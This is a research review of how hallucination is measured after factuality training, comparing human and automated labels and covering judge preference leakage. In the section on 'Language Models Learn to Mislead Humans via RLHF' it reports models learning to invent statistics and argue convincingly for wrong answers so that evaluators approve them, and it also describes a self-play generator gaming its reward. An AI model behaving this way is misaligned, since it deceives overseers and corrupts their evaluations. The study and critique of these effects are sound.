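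| Style | Responses in which crowd workers found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one | Lowest possible miss rate for the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column assumes that the researchers were right and that the crowd workers raised no false alarms. The assertive instruction halved the number of responses with factual errors according to the crowd's labels, but slightly increased it according to the researchers' labels. The pattern was similar for responses that misrepresented the request, including the article to be summarized, so this discrepancy affects both senses of hallucination.

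Judging from their percentages, the researchers labelled only about 50 to 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two responses. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The gap between their labels and the crowd's, however, is much too large to be explained by the sample size. Pay may help explain it. The crowd workers received £0.60 per pair of responses and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

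Crowd workers also confused truth with relevance. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response to a different prompt, the workers marked it as less factual. A training method that keeps answers on topic could therefore score better on factuality without reducing false statements.

In this experiment the tone came from a prompt, and the evidence that training has the same effect is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but those models differed from it in many other ways.

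### Approval of wrong answers after preference training

Training on human preferences could teach a model to exploit annotators' weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human evaluations of models before and after such training. A version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs.

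Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run tests. They evaluated both versions' outputs on 250 questions for each task. They didn't know which version had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. The table gives the evaluators' miss rates on questions that both versions got wrong.

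| Task and source of the training reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

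Accuracy barely changed, so a comparison that relied on these evaluators would have shown a gain of 6 to 14 points, almost all of it false. In the first row, approval rose much less than the miss rate because evaluators also rejected more right answers. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the published error rates imply that the share of all outputs that were wrong but approved rose by about 11 percentage points, and the share that were right but rejected rose by about 5.

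The evaluators spent at least as much time on the models' outputs after training as on those from before. On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward the inventions were more convincing and the arguments more consistent. One evaluator cited an answer's made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing with it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found in the code that training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. The model therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models were not given the passage at all. When they reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning, reward and true accuracy rose together. When they put the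 cuts back, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts alone may not explain it.

Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice and that real reviewers cannot check long passages either. Even so, the criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about how often ordinary preference training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and their findings do not undermine its result for the models people judged. The evaluators' miss rates for two versions of one model differed by more than 20 points, even though they did not know which version was which.

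The time limit probably made this worse. A 5,000-token passage takes far longer than three minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit.

### When a fact checker labels better than people

Careful human labels are expensive for long answers. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, which covers about 10 to 16 minutes at their hourly rates to check 26 to 41 claims. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, annotators earned $2 for a paragraph with 21 claims and took three to five minutes, or roughly 9 to 14 seconds per claim. At $4 each, the three sets of 183 biographies in the opening table would cost about $2,200 to label once and $4,400 to label twice. According to Zhao and colleagues' figures, SAFE costs about an eighth as much per answer as Min and colleagues' annotators.

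Cheaper labels can also be better. According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), SAFE's developers reported that it sometimes did better than crowd annotators without special expertise. One objection is that SAFE's developers themselves decided who was right in a sample of the disagreements.

A small bias in such decisions can change the result. Suppose a checker and a group of annotators disagree on 200 of 1,000 claims, and a referee sides with the checker on 120. The checker then appears to be four points more accurate. If the referee wrongly favoured the checker on 20 of those claims, the two were equally accurate. The referee also doesn't review the 800 claims on which they agreed, where both may be wrong. An outside referee who sees the evidence for each label, but not whether a person or a program chose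 it, would give a more convincing result.

Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each prompt and then added false statements to one, so they knew which answer was better without having anyone judge it. Three non-expert annotators, asked to pick the better answer, called 18% of pairs a tie and chose correctly in 76.8% of the rest. GPT-4o with a search tool based on SAFE was right 81% of the time. Without search, it scored 63% with a simple prompt and 78% with a detailed one, so the annotators were no better than a well-prompted judge.

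Other studies find weaknesses in crowd labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found language models more accurate and consistent than crowd workers at labelling whether a text agrees with its source. Combining several workers' labels can help. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns hate speech, agreement between pairs of crowd workers had a kappa of only 0.47, but agreement between an expert and the crowd's majority vote reached 0.73. But as with a panel of judges, a majority vote will not help much if confident wording misleads most of the workers.

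Experts can do badly too when a claim requires long research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check AI-written research reports in fields where the specialists had published. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and the experts labelled 60.8% of these correctly. Labelling every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The published figures imply that the experts missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

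The same experts did much better when they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI fact-checking agents. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, 90.9% of their labels were correct. In the first round, they accepted about 80% of the agent's useful corrections and rejected about 83% of its wrong suggestions. When the expert and the agent had both been wrong, the expert never reached the correct label, so errors the agent fails to catch can remain in the human labels. The project took over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

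Human labels are most likely to be worse than a good automated fact checker's when non-experts have to look up many facts quickly. People are still the better choice when a claim depends on context or can be read in more than one way, or when the checker also supplied the training feedback. For specialist claims, the best option may be an expert who can review a checker's evidence.

### A protocol for labelling training methods

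1. Write the guidelines before anyone sees the results. They should state which sense of hallucination applies, which sources count, how to use the four labels and how to treat hedged claims. Train the annotators on examples from every version of the model.

2. Hide the training method. Remove model names, mix the versions in each batch and randomize their order. If possible, the same annotator should label all versions' answers to a prompt, so that differences in strictness cancel out. An annotator learns from the first answer, which is another reason to randomize.

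3. Reduce the influence of tone. Show annotators each claim in plain wording, with the full answer available for context, but keep words such as "probably" because they change the claim. This should make confident writing less persuasive, though neither Hosking and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested it.

4. Give everyone the same evidence and require a link or quotation for every label, including "supported". An annotator who only has to justify objections has an incentive to approve.

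5. Pay by the hour, set no tight limit and record the time spent on each version. A pilot will show how long the claims take. For biographies, a few minutes per answer is probably too little.

6. Have two people label each claim independently. If that costs too much, double-label the same share of answers from each method. A third person should settle disagreements by looking at both sets of evidence, without knowing the method, and may leave a claim as "cannot tell". A second look is worth paying for even with careful annotators. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), an extra round of checking 106 cases led to 65 revised annotations.

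7. Plant known errors of the same kinds in each version's answers, keeping that version's style. Then compare how many of them annotators miss in each version. A later section covers how many answers such an audit needs.

8. Use trained crowd workers for facts that an ordinary search can settle, and experts for medicine, law or research. Test both groups on known answers first, since a qualification does not guarantee careful checking.

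9. Control the use of AI. A crowd worker who pastes claims into a chatbot turns a human label into the verdict of an unknown LLM judge, possibly the model that supplied the training feedback. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled copying and pasting for this reason. If a model suggests possible errors to annotators, it should do so for every version and have played no part in the training.

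10. For each version, publish the counts of all four labels, the agreement counts and kappa, and the number of labels that changed after a disagreement.

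## Checking what the judge shares with the training feedback

A judge can be accurate on average and still overrate a model trained on that judge's scores. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check the claims in a smaller model's answers against Wikipedia. They then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, and its precision on biographies rose from 48.7% to 53.0%. They measured this gain with the same judge and the same copy of Wikipedia, so some of the 4.3 points may come from false claims that Qwen accepts and that training made more common.

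The feedback source and the judge are related if they are the same model, if one derives from the other, or if they belong to the same model family. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied all three cases in *Preference Leakage*. They use that term for when a model picks up the judge's preferences through its training data and the judge then gives it a higher score for showing them. Because this can happen when the two are related, relatedness is one reason to expect the correlated errors that inflate a gain in the selection formula given earlier.

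### Listing the models behind a result

Some of a paper's models may appear only in an appendix, so it helps to collect all the models in one list.

1. Data: write down who or what wrote the prompts and example answers, and any model that filtered or revised them.
2. Preference labels: write down who compared the answers, and what evidence they had.
3. Reward: write down every model that contributes to the score. The main method of Li, Wang and colleagues, for example, combines its factuality rewards with a small reward for general quality from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, which brings in the Llama family.
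4. Policy (the model in training): write down the exact starting version and any model whose outputs it has already learned from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, is a Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1.
5. Judge: write down every model that extracts claims, writes search queries, labels claims or compares answers in the final test.

The next step is to compare each model under "judge" with each model under "data", "preference labels" and "reward", and mark each pair as the same model, one derived from the other, same family, no known link or undisclosed. An undisclosed model should not count as unrelated. The list should also include the evidence each model reads, because two unrelated models can make the same mistake after reading the same incomplete page.

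Some links are probably harmless. Li, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both as a second judge and to generate some of their training prompts. But it neither wrote nor chose the training answers, so its preferences were unlikely to influence the trained model. A link between the policy and the judge also matters less, because self-preference doesn't create a gain if it raises every version's score equally.

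The table below applies the list to five methods, beginning with InstructGPT from the first section. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) presented the evaluator FENCE in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*. They also tested their own implementation of Self-Alignment for Factuality, a 2024 method in which a model scores its own answers. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write hallucinations and another to detect them.

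| Method | Training answers | Feedback source | Starting model | Final scorer | Link between feedback and scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences: InstructGPT | Contractors and the model | Contractors, through a reward model | GPT-3 | Contractors | People with similar instructions |
| RLAIF: FENCE | The model, with revisions | FENCE, built on Llama3-8B-chat | Llama3-8B-chat | Llama3-70B-chat extracts claims; labelling model undisclosed | Same claim extractor and search tools; otherwise unknown |
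| RLAIF: Hallucination Self-Play | The model | A detector built on the same starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human labels | The detector first learned from labels in the same dataset |
| Self-rewarding: Self-Alignment for Factuality | The model | The model, without outside evidence | Llama3-8B-chat | Same as for FENCE | Unknown |
| Fact checker's reward: DPO with FActScore | The model | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Wikipedia | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Wikipedia | Same model and evidence |

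Sometimes the same model writes the answers and judges them. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting GPT-5 to reduce hallucination, with GPT-5 as the judge. Adding structured data to the prompt beat the ordinary prompt in all 100 runs of one task. The paper lists the shared model as a limitation. The result shows that GPT-5 consistently preferred these answers, but only another scorer could establish that they contained fewer false claims.

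### Separate evaluators and models that grade themselves

Xie and colleagues built FENCE because they expected a model that checks its own answers to be biased. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-chat on datasets in which people had judged claims made by language models, and taught it to explain its verdicts. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims, the model's average Youden's J rose from 0.33 to 0.49, just below GPT-4's 0.51.

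To train a model with FENCE, the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, gathered evidence for every claim and had FENCE label each one. The model then revised the unsupported claims, correcting a claim if the subject seemed to be within its knowledge and deleting it otherwise. FENCE scored the original and revised answers, and the best answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning and preferred answers for DPO. On biographies, Llama3-8B-chat's precision rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. Supported claims per biography also rose, from 17.8 to 20.4, so the gain in precision did not come only from removing claims.

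The separate evaluator accounts for part of this gain. In a simpler experiment, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its best-scoring answers. Precision reached 52.5% when the model selected those answers itself and 56.3% when FENCE selected them. FENCE did better even though it was derived from the same model that was being trained.

Even with a separate evaluator, the final test is not independent if FENCE also labelled the test claims, because the measured gain then includes any mistakes the model learned from FENCE. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, which has its own fine-tuned evaluator, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 58.9% to 67.1%, so at least some of the improvement probably does not depend on FENCE's mistakes.

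Self-Alignment for Factuality uses no outside evidence during training. The model learns to estimate whether its own claims are true, scores several answers to each prompt, and trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. This can discourage claims that the model rates as uncertain, but a false claim will be treated as true if the model gives it a high probability. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the method raised precision on biographies from 51.0% to 56.8% and slightly increased the number of supported claims.

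A similar self-evaluation method did worse when Li, Wang and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-14B. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, precision rose from 68.5% to 71.8%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from about 39 to 15. When prompted to consider both factuality and completeness, GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answer in under 9% of comparisons.

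Hallucination Self-Play aims to produce a better detector of hallucinations, meaning claims that the source document does not support. One copy of the model, the generator, earns a reward for writing hallucinations that the other copy, the detector, usually misses. The detector then trains on these examples. In an early form of the reward, the generator could succeed by writing faithful answers, which the detector rightly did not flag. Yang and colleagues therefore added automatic checks, such as whether the answer mentioned names missing from the document. When they removed these checks, the average reward reached 1.0, but none of the ten answers they read contained a hallucination, compared with nine in ten with all the safeguards in place.

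The detector was tested on human labels, so agreeing with its own generator could not raise its score. After three rounds its F1 was 74.3%, compared with 70.1% for a detector trained by reinforcement learning on human-labelled examples alone. A developer who trains a model on feedback from a closely related model can still get trustworthy results by keeping the related model out of the final test.

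### The preference leakage experiments

Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge favours models trained on that judge's own answers. They took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used the pretrained versions of both students (the models that learn from the answers) to avoid influence from earlier instruction training on other models' outputs.

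The three large models then served as judges. They compared pairs of students on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805. To score the leakage between two judges, A and B, take the student trained on A's answers. Let $W_{AA}$ be its win rate according to judge A, and $W_{AB}$ its win rate according to judge B. Its leakage is

$$L_A = \frac{W_{AA}-M_A}{M_A},\qquad M_A=\frac{W_{AA}+W_{AB}}{2}$$

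The preference leakage score is the average of $L_A$ and the corresponding figure for B's student. Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own judge and 40% according to the other. The mean is 50%, and 60% is ten percentage points, or one fifth, above it, so the score is 20%.

In one AlpacaEval comparison, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. Each judge rated its own student as better. The score for this pair is 18.4%.

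| Pair of judges | Score with Mistral-7B | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

These scores measure disagreement between judges, which is not quite the same as bias. If one judge fairly rates two students as equal and the other gives its own student 70%, the score is about 21%, although only one judge is biased. If both judges favour the same student equally, the score is zero. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither is biased, or that both score similar answers highly.

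Human comparisons can help separate these explanations. Three annotators compared the students' answers on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to the annotators' majority votes, and Llama favoured its own least.

The leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini also appeared with Chinese questions and with rewritten judging prompts, though rewriting the Arena-Hard prompt raised the score from 28.7% to 38.7%. When Li, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the judge's answers in the training data with answers from people or other models, leakage fell as the judge's share fell, but they found no share below which it disappeared. Smaller student models tended to show more leakage, perhaps because they learn repeated features such as formatting more readily than content.

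The effect on one public leaderboard looks modest. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT models' outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Three models are too few to rule out other causes.

### How leakage depends on relatedness and training

Li, Sun and colleagues also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers. They used only Mistral-7B as the student and only judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

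| Who wrote the training answers | Who judged | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two models | 23.6% |
| A Mistral model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
| A Mistral model trained on the judge's answers, using different prompts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same series | 8.9% |
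| GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, from older series | 2.8% |

Using an intermediate model removed little of the leakage. If a Mistral model learned from GPT-4o and then wrote a paper's training data, a GPT-4o judge might still favour the result, even though the paper could truthfully say that a Mistral model wrote the data. The list should therefore go back at least one step beyond the model that wrote the data.

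Switching to another judge from the same series reduced the score by more than half, and switching to an older series reduced it further. But the older judges are weaker. A judge that often chooses at random gives both students win rates near 50%, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is related to them. The 2.8% figure may therefore overstate the benefit of choosing a less closely related judge.

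The way a model learns matters at least as much. The score was 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% for DPO and −2.7% for in-context examples, where the prompt included four of the judge's answers but the model wasn't trained on them. In the DPO experiment, the student first learned from human-written examples. It then wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one. The student therefore learned from the judge's choices instead of learning to reproduce the judge's text, as it did in supervised fine-tuning.

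This can bias a comparison even when every method uses the same feedback source and the same judge. Suppose a researcher trains one model on GPT-4o's answers with supervised fine-tuning and another on GPT-4o's preferences with DPO, then uses GPT-4o to judge both. If students are evenly matched and judges equally biased, a leakage score of 23.6% means that a student's win rate is about 12 points higher when the judge is the model that supplied its training data, and a score of 5.2% means about 3 points higher. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore start roughly nine points ahead of DPO. A third model trained on human preferences would have neither advantage, so it could finish last even if all three were equally good.

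### Applying the results to hallucination

The experiments make leakage in hallucination scores plausible but do not measure it. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the judge chooses which answer is better overall. It may prefer one answer for its tone or layout without judging the claims in either answer differently.

Li, Sun and colleagues also found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on subjective ones, such as writing. Checking a birth date is closer to the first kind, particularly when the judge has a reference answer. Deciding whether a document supports a vague claim leaves more room for preference. The evidence on learning methods is even more limited because it comes from one student model and one pair of judges. The same comparison might have found no difference between methods with GPT-4o and Llama, which showed almost no leakage after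 supervised fine-tuning.

Leakage seems to happen mainly through style. A small classifier could tell from a student's answers which large model had taught the student in 82.4% of cases, against about a third by guessing. The judges did poorly when asked to identify their own students' answers. They may respond to familiar features without identifying their source, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is not a useful test for leakage.

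Leakage could also enter hallucination labels when a judge writes the training answers and passes on the shared false beliefs described earlier. One wrong date might barely affect a preference score, but it counts in a hallucination score. Leakage in hallucination scores could therefore be smaller than 23.6% because claims are less subjective, or it could be substantial because the training answers transmit the judge's mistakes. Smaller leakage is more likely when the judge has good evidence, and substantial leakage is more likely when it relies on memory.

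None of these experiments compares hallucination labels from related and unrelated judges on the same outputs. The nearest case is another result from Li, Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with a FActScore reward. Precision on LongFact, as scored by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rose from 76.0% to 78.0%, while the number of supported claims barely changed. But GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model in only 30% of comparisons. This does not show that the trained model hallucinated more, because GPT-4.1 judged completeness as well as factuality and did not label individual claims.

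A direct test could use the same crossed design as the leakage experiments but measure hallucination rates instead of win rates. In this invented example, two models start from the same checkpoint, and each is trained on feedback from a different judge.

| | Rate according to judge A | Rate according to judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A's feedback | 20% | 25% |
| Model trained on B's feedback | 24% | 21% |

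Each judge scores its own model four points better. A difference in overall strictness cannot explain this, because a stricter judge would raise both rates in its column. The reversal suggests leakage, but the researcher would need claims with trusted labels to tell which judge is wrong and by how much.

### Choosing between an unrelated judge and an accurate one

The judge with the fewest links to the training feedback may not be the most accurate. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) had to choose a judge to compare DPO with their own method, which turns about 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a model without changing its weights. The instructed model was Qwen 2.5 32B, and Gemma, DeepSeek and Kimi models derived the principles behind the instructions.

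They wanted a judge from none of these families and tested two candidates on pairs with known preferences. On 20 pairs about truthfulness, GLM-5.1 chose correctly 60% of the time and GPT-5.5 80%. On 20 mathematics pairs, GLM-5.1 scored 70% and GPT-5.5 only 50%, no better than guessing. Because of the mathematics result, they made GLM-5.1 the main judge for all the tasks. Both candidates were equally unrelated to the other models, so this choice did not trade accuracy for independence. But the gap on truthfulness shows how much accuracy such a trade could lose in a study of hallucination, where truthfulness matters more than mathematics.

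A judge's errors shrink the measured lead in win rate just as they shrink the measured gain in hallucination rate. If the judge picks the better answer with probability $q$, regardless of which model wrote it, its J is $2q-1$. Suppose the trained model is better on 70% of prompts, 20 points above an even result. A judge that is right 80% of the time has a J of 0.6 and gives a win rate of 62%, a lead of 12 points, while one that is right 60% of the time has a J of 0.2 and gives 54%, a lead of 4 points. The weaker judge therefore needs about nine times as many prompts to detect the lead equally well.

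More prompts can make up for that loss, but they cannot remove a bias towards the trained model. If two models are equally good and leakage adds ten points, the trained model's win rate under an accurate but related judge will settle at 60%, however many prompts are used. An unrelated judge of moderate accuracy is therefore usually safer for supporting a claim that training reduces hallucination, provided it is clearly better than guessing and makes mistakes equally often on both models.

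Twenty pairs are too few to tell which kind of judge one has. The scores of 60% and 80% mean 12 and 16 correct choices. A judge that guessed at random would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time, so the truthfulness test does not firmly establish that GLM-5.1 beats chance, although Krishnan and colleagues say it clearly does. Reliably telling a 60% judge from an 80% judge takes about 80 pairs for each.

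Their preliminary experiments also show that a judge does not always favour a method that used a related model. In one setup, a Gemma model helped write the instructions, and a Gemma judge and GLM-5.1 each compared the resulting answers with DPO's. On the truthfulness prompts, the Gemma judge gave the instructions a win rate of 93%, against 68% from GLM-5.1. Averaged over all seven datasets, however, the Gemma judge gave 65% and GLM-5.1 gave 69%. These were not controlled tests of the effect of relatedness, and the truthfulness samples were small, but the figures suggest that the size and direction of any bias can depend on the task.

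A practical approach is to exclude judges with a known link to the training feedback, then test the rest on claims like those in the study. If none is accurate enough, giving an unrelated judge reference answers or source documents may make it so. If only a related judge is accurate enough, a paper should disclose the link and also report an unrelated judge's result. If the two results differ on the gain, people should label a sample of the claims the judges scored differently.

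### Removing style and calibrating the judge

If leakage occurs through style, rewriting the answers before the judge sees them should reduce it. Li, Sun and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of surface feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Judges | Original answers | Without style | Without formatting | Without distinctive wording |
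|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Removing style nearly halved the score for GPT and Gemini but reduced it by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. The remaining leakage may come from content or from features that the rewriting left behind.

Scoring a hallucination benchmark claim by claim removes much of the style, because the judge receives short statements instead of a finished answer. Rewriting can drop a hedge and so change the claim, so someone should compare a sample of rewritten claims with the originals. The list of models the judge depends on should also include the rewriting model. Rewording will not help when the judge and the trained model have learned the same wrong date.

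A second experiment compared GPT-4's verdicts with human preferences on answers from related models such as Vicuna. Li, Sun and colleagues calculated how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. A result of zero would mean that GPT-4 made both mistakes equally often.

| Remedy | Difference between the two error rates |
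|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points |
| Tell the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase | 18.7 |
| Subtract one overall estimate of bias | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing did not help here, although rewriting reduced leakage in the other experiment. The two experiments used different answers and different measures, so researchers cannot assume that rewriting will work for a new judge.

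Contextual calibration, which estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusts each new verdict for it, worked best. A single correction for all comparisons made the imbalance worse, which suggests the bias varies with the kind of question. Li, Sun and colleagues call these results preliminary, and an imbalance of 7.3 points is still larger than many reported gains in factuality.

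To use this method for hallucination, a researcher would need separate claims from every version of the model, with trusted labels. Without them, a low hallucination rate for the trained model could reflect either the judge's bias or a real improvement, and a calibration that simply pushed the versions' rates together would erase the improvement along with the bias.

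## Scoring all training methods with one common evaluation

The opening table came from one group's experiment with one checker. Chen and colleagues then trained the same model by reinforcement learning and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Their results show how much the apparent winner depends on what a researcher measures besides precision.

### A reward made from a fact checker and a judge

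The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. An answer in the wrong format earns a reward of −1. For any other answer, let $T$ be the number of claims that VeriScore extracts and $F$ the number it labels as supported. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

where $w$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if it does not. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1 for their main model, so beating the original answer was worth about as much as ten points of precision. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. GPT-4o decided the win rates.

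| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning for: | | | |
| precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
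| precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail had the highest VeriScore precision and made more supported claims than all but one of the others, yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers almost two thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the trained model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. DPO and the main model have almost identical precision, so the choice between them also depends on the win rate.

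The detail term may not fully account for the 74.5%. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Chen and colleagues give one result per setting, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

They changed several parts of the scoring between training and evaluation.

| Part | In training | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model that extracts claims | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | VeriScore's fine-tuned Mistral model |
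| Model that labels claims | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | VeriScore's fine-tuned Llama 3 model |
| Evidence | Google Search | Google Search |
| What counts as a success | Any supported claim, relevant or not | The same |
| Judge | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
| Answer the judge compares against | The original model's | The original model's |

A quirk of Llama-3.3-70B's claim extraction would probably disappear when the models changed. But both versions could pass a false claim that appears on a popular web page, or a true but irrelevant one. Both labelling models also belong to the Llama family. Chen and colleagues call the switch partial evidence that their model had not just learned to score well on one version of VeriScore, which seems fair. But without human labels, we cannot tell how much of the 23-point gain came from mistakes that the two versions share.

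### Five methods and their original tests

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent attempt to reproduce this method and four others. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO, after the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses.

Lin and colleagues developed FLAME after finding that unfamiliar facts in training examples make a model hallucinate more. The model first sorts instructions by whether they need a factual answer. It is then trained on its own answers to the factual instructions and on human-written answers to the rest. DPO follows, using some preference pairs chosen by the model itself for helpfulness and others by a retrieval-based checker for precision.

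In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer instead of a pair of answers. This let them label individual sentences as well as whole answers. GPT-3.5, given Wikipedia passages, supplied the factual labels for training and also scored the main test.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason at length before answering. Its reward has one part for the final answer, one for the format, and one for the share of facts in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports. For the final answer, the model gets 2 points if it is right, 1 if it declines to answer, and −1 if it is wrong.

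In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model knew the answer and how consistently it answered. They added this estimate to the prompt in words and trained the model with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. A second model then corrected the answers using Wikipedia.

| Method | Model | Original test | Measure | Result |
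|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Llama-2 70B | 183 biographies | FActScore precision | 47.9%, against 42.3% with standard training |
| FactAlign | Gemma-2B | Long answers about specific things (LongFact) | F1@100 | 61.7% → 86.5% |
| KnowRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 300 short questions from SimpleQA | Questions answered wrongly | 78.0% → 57.7% |
| FactGRPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Six sets of long-answer questions | VeriScore precision | 45.0% → 68.1% |
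| FAITH | Llama-3-8B | Three sets of short questions | "Known" questions answered correctly | 74.3%, against 61.5% with SFT |

These gains measure different things, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which method is best. FactAlign's 25-point gain comes almost entirely from longer answers. The average number of claims doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. If precision had risen by the same amount but the number of claims had stayed the same, F1@100 would have been about 64%.

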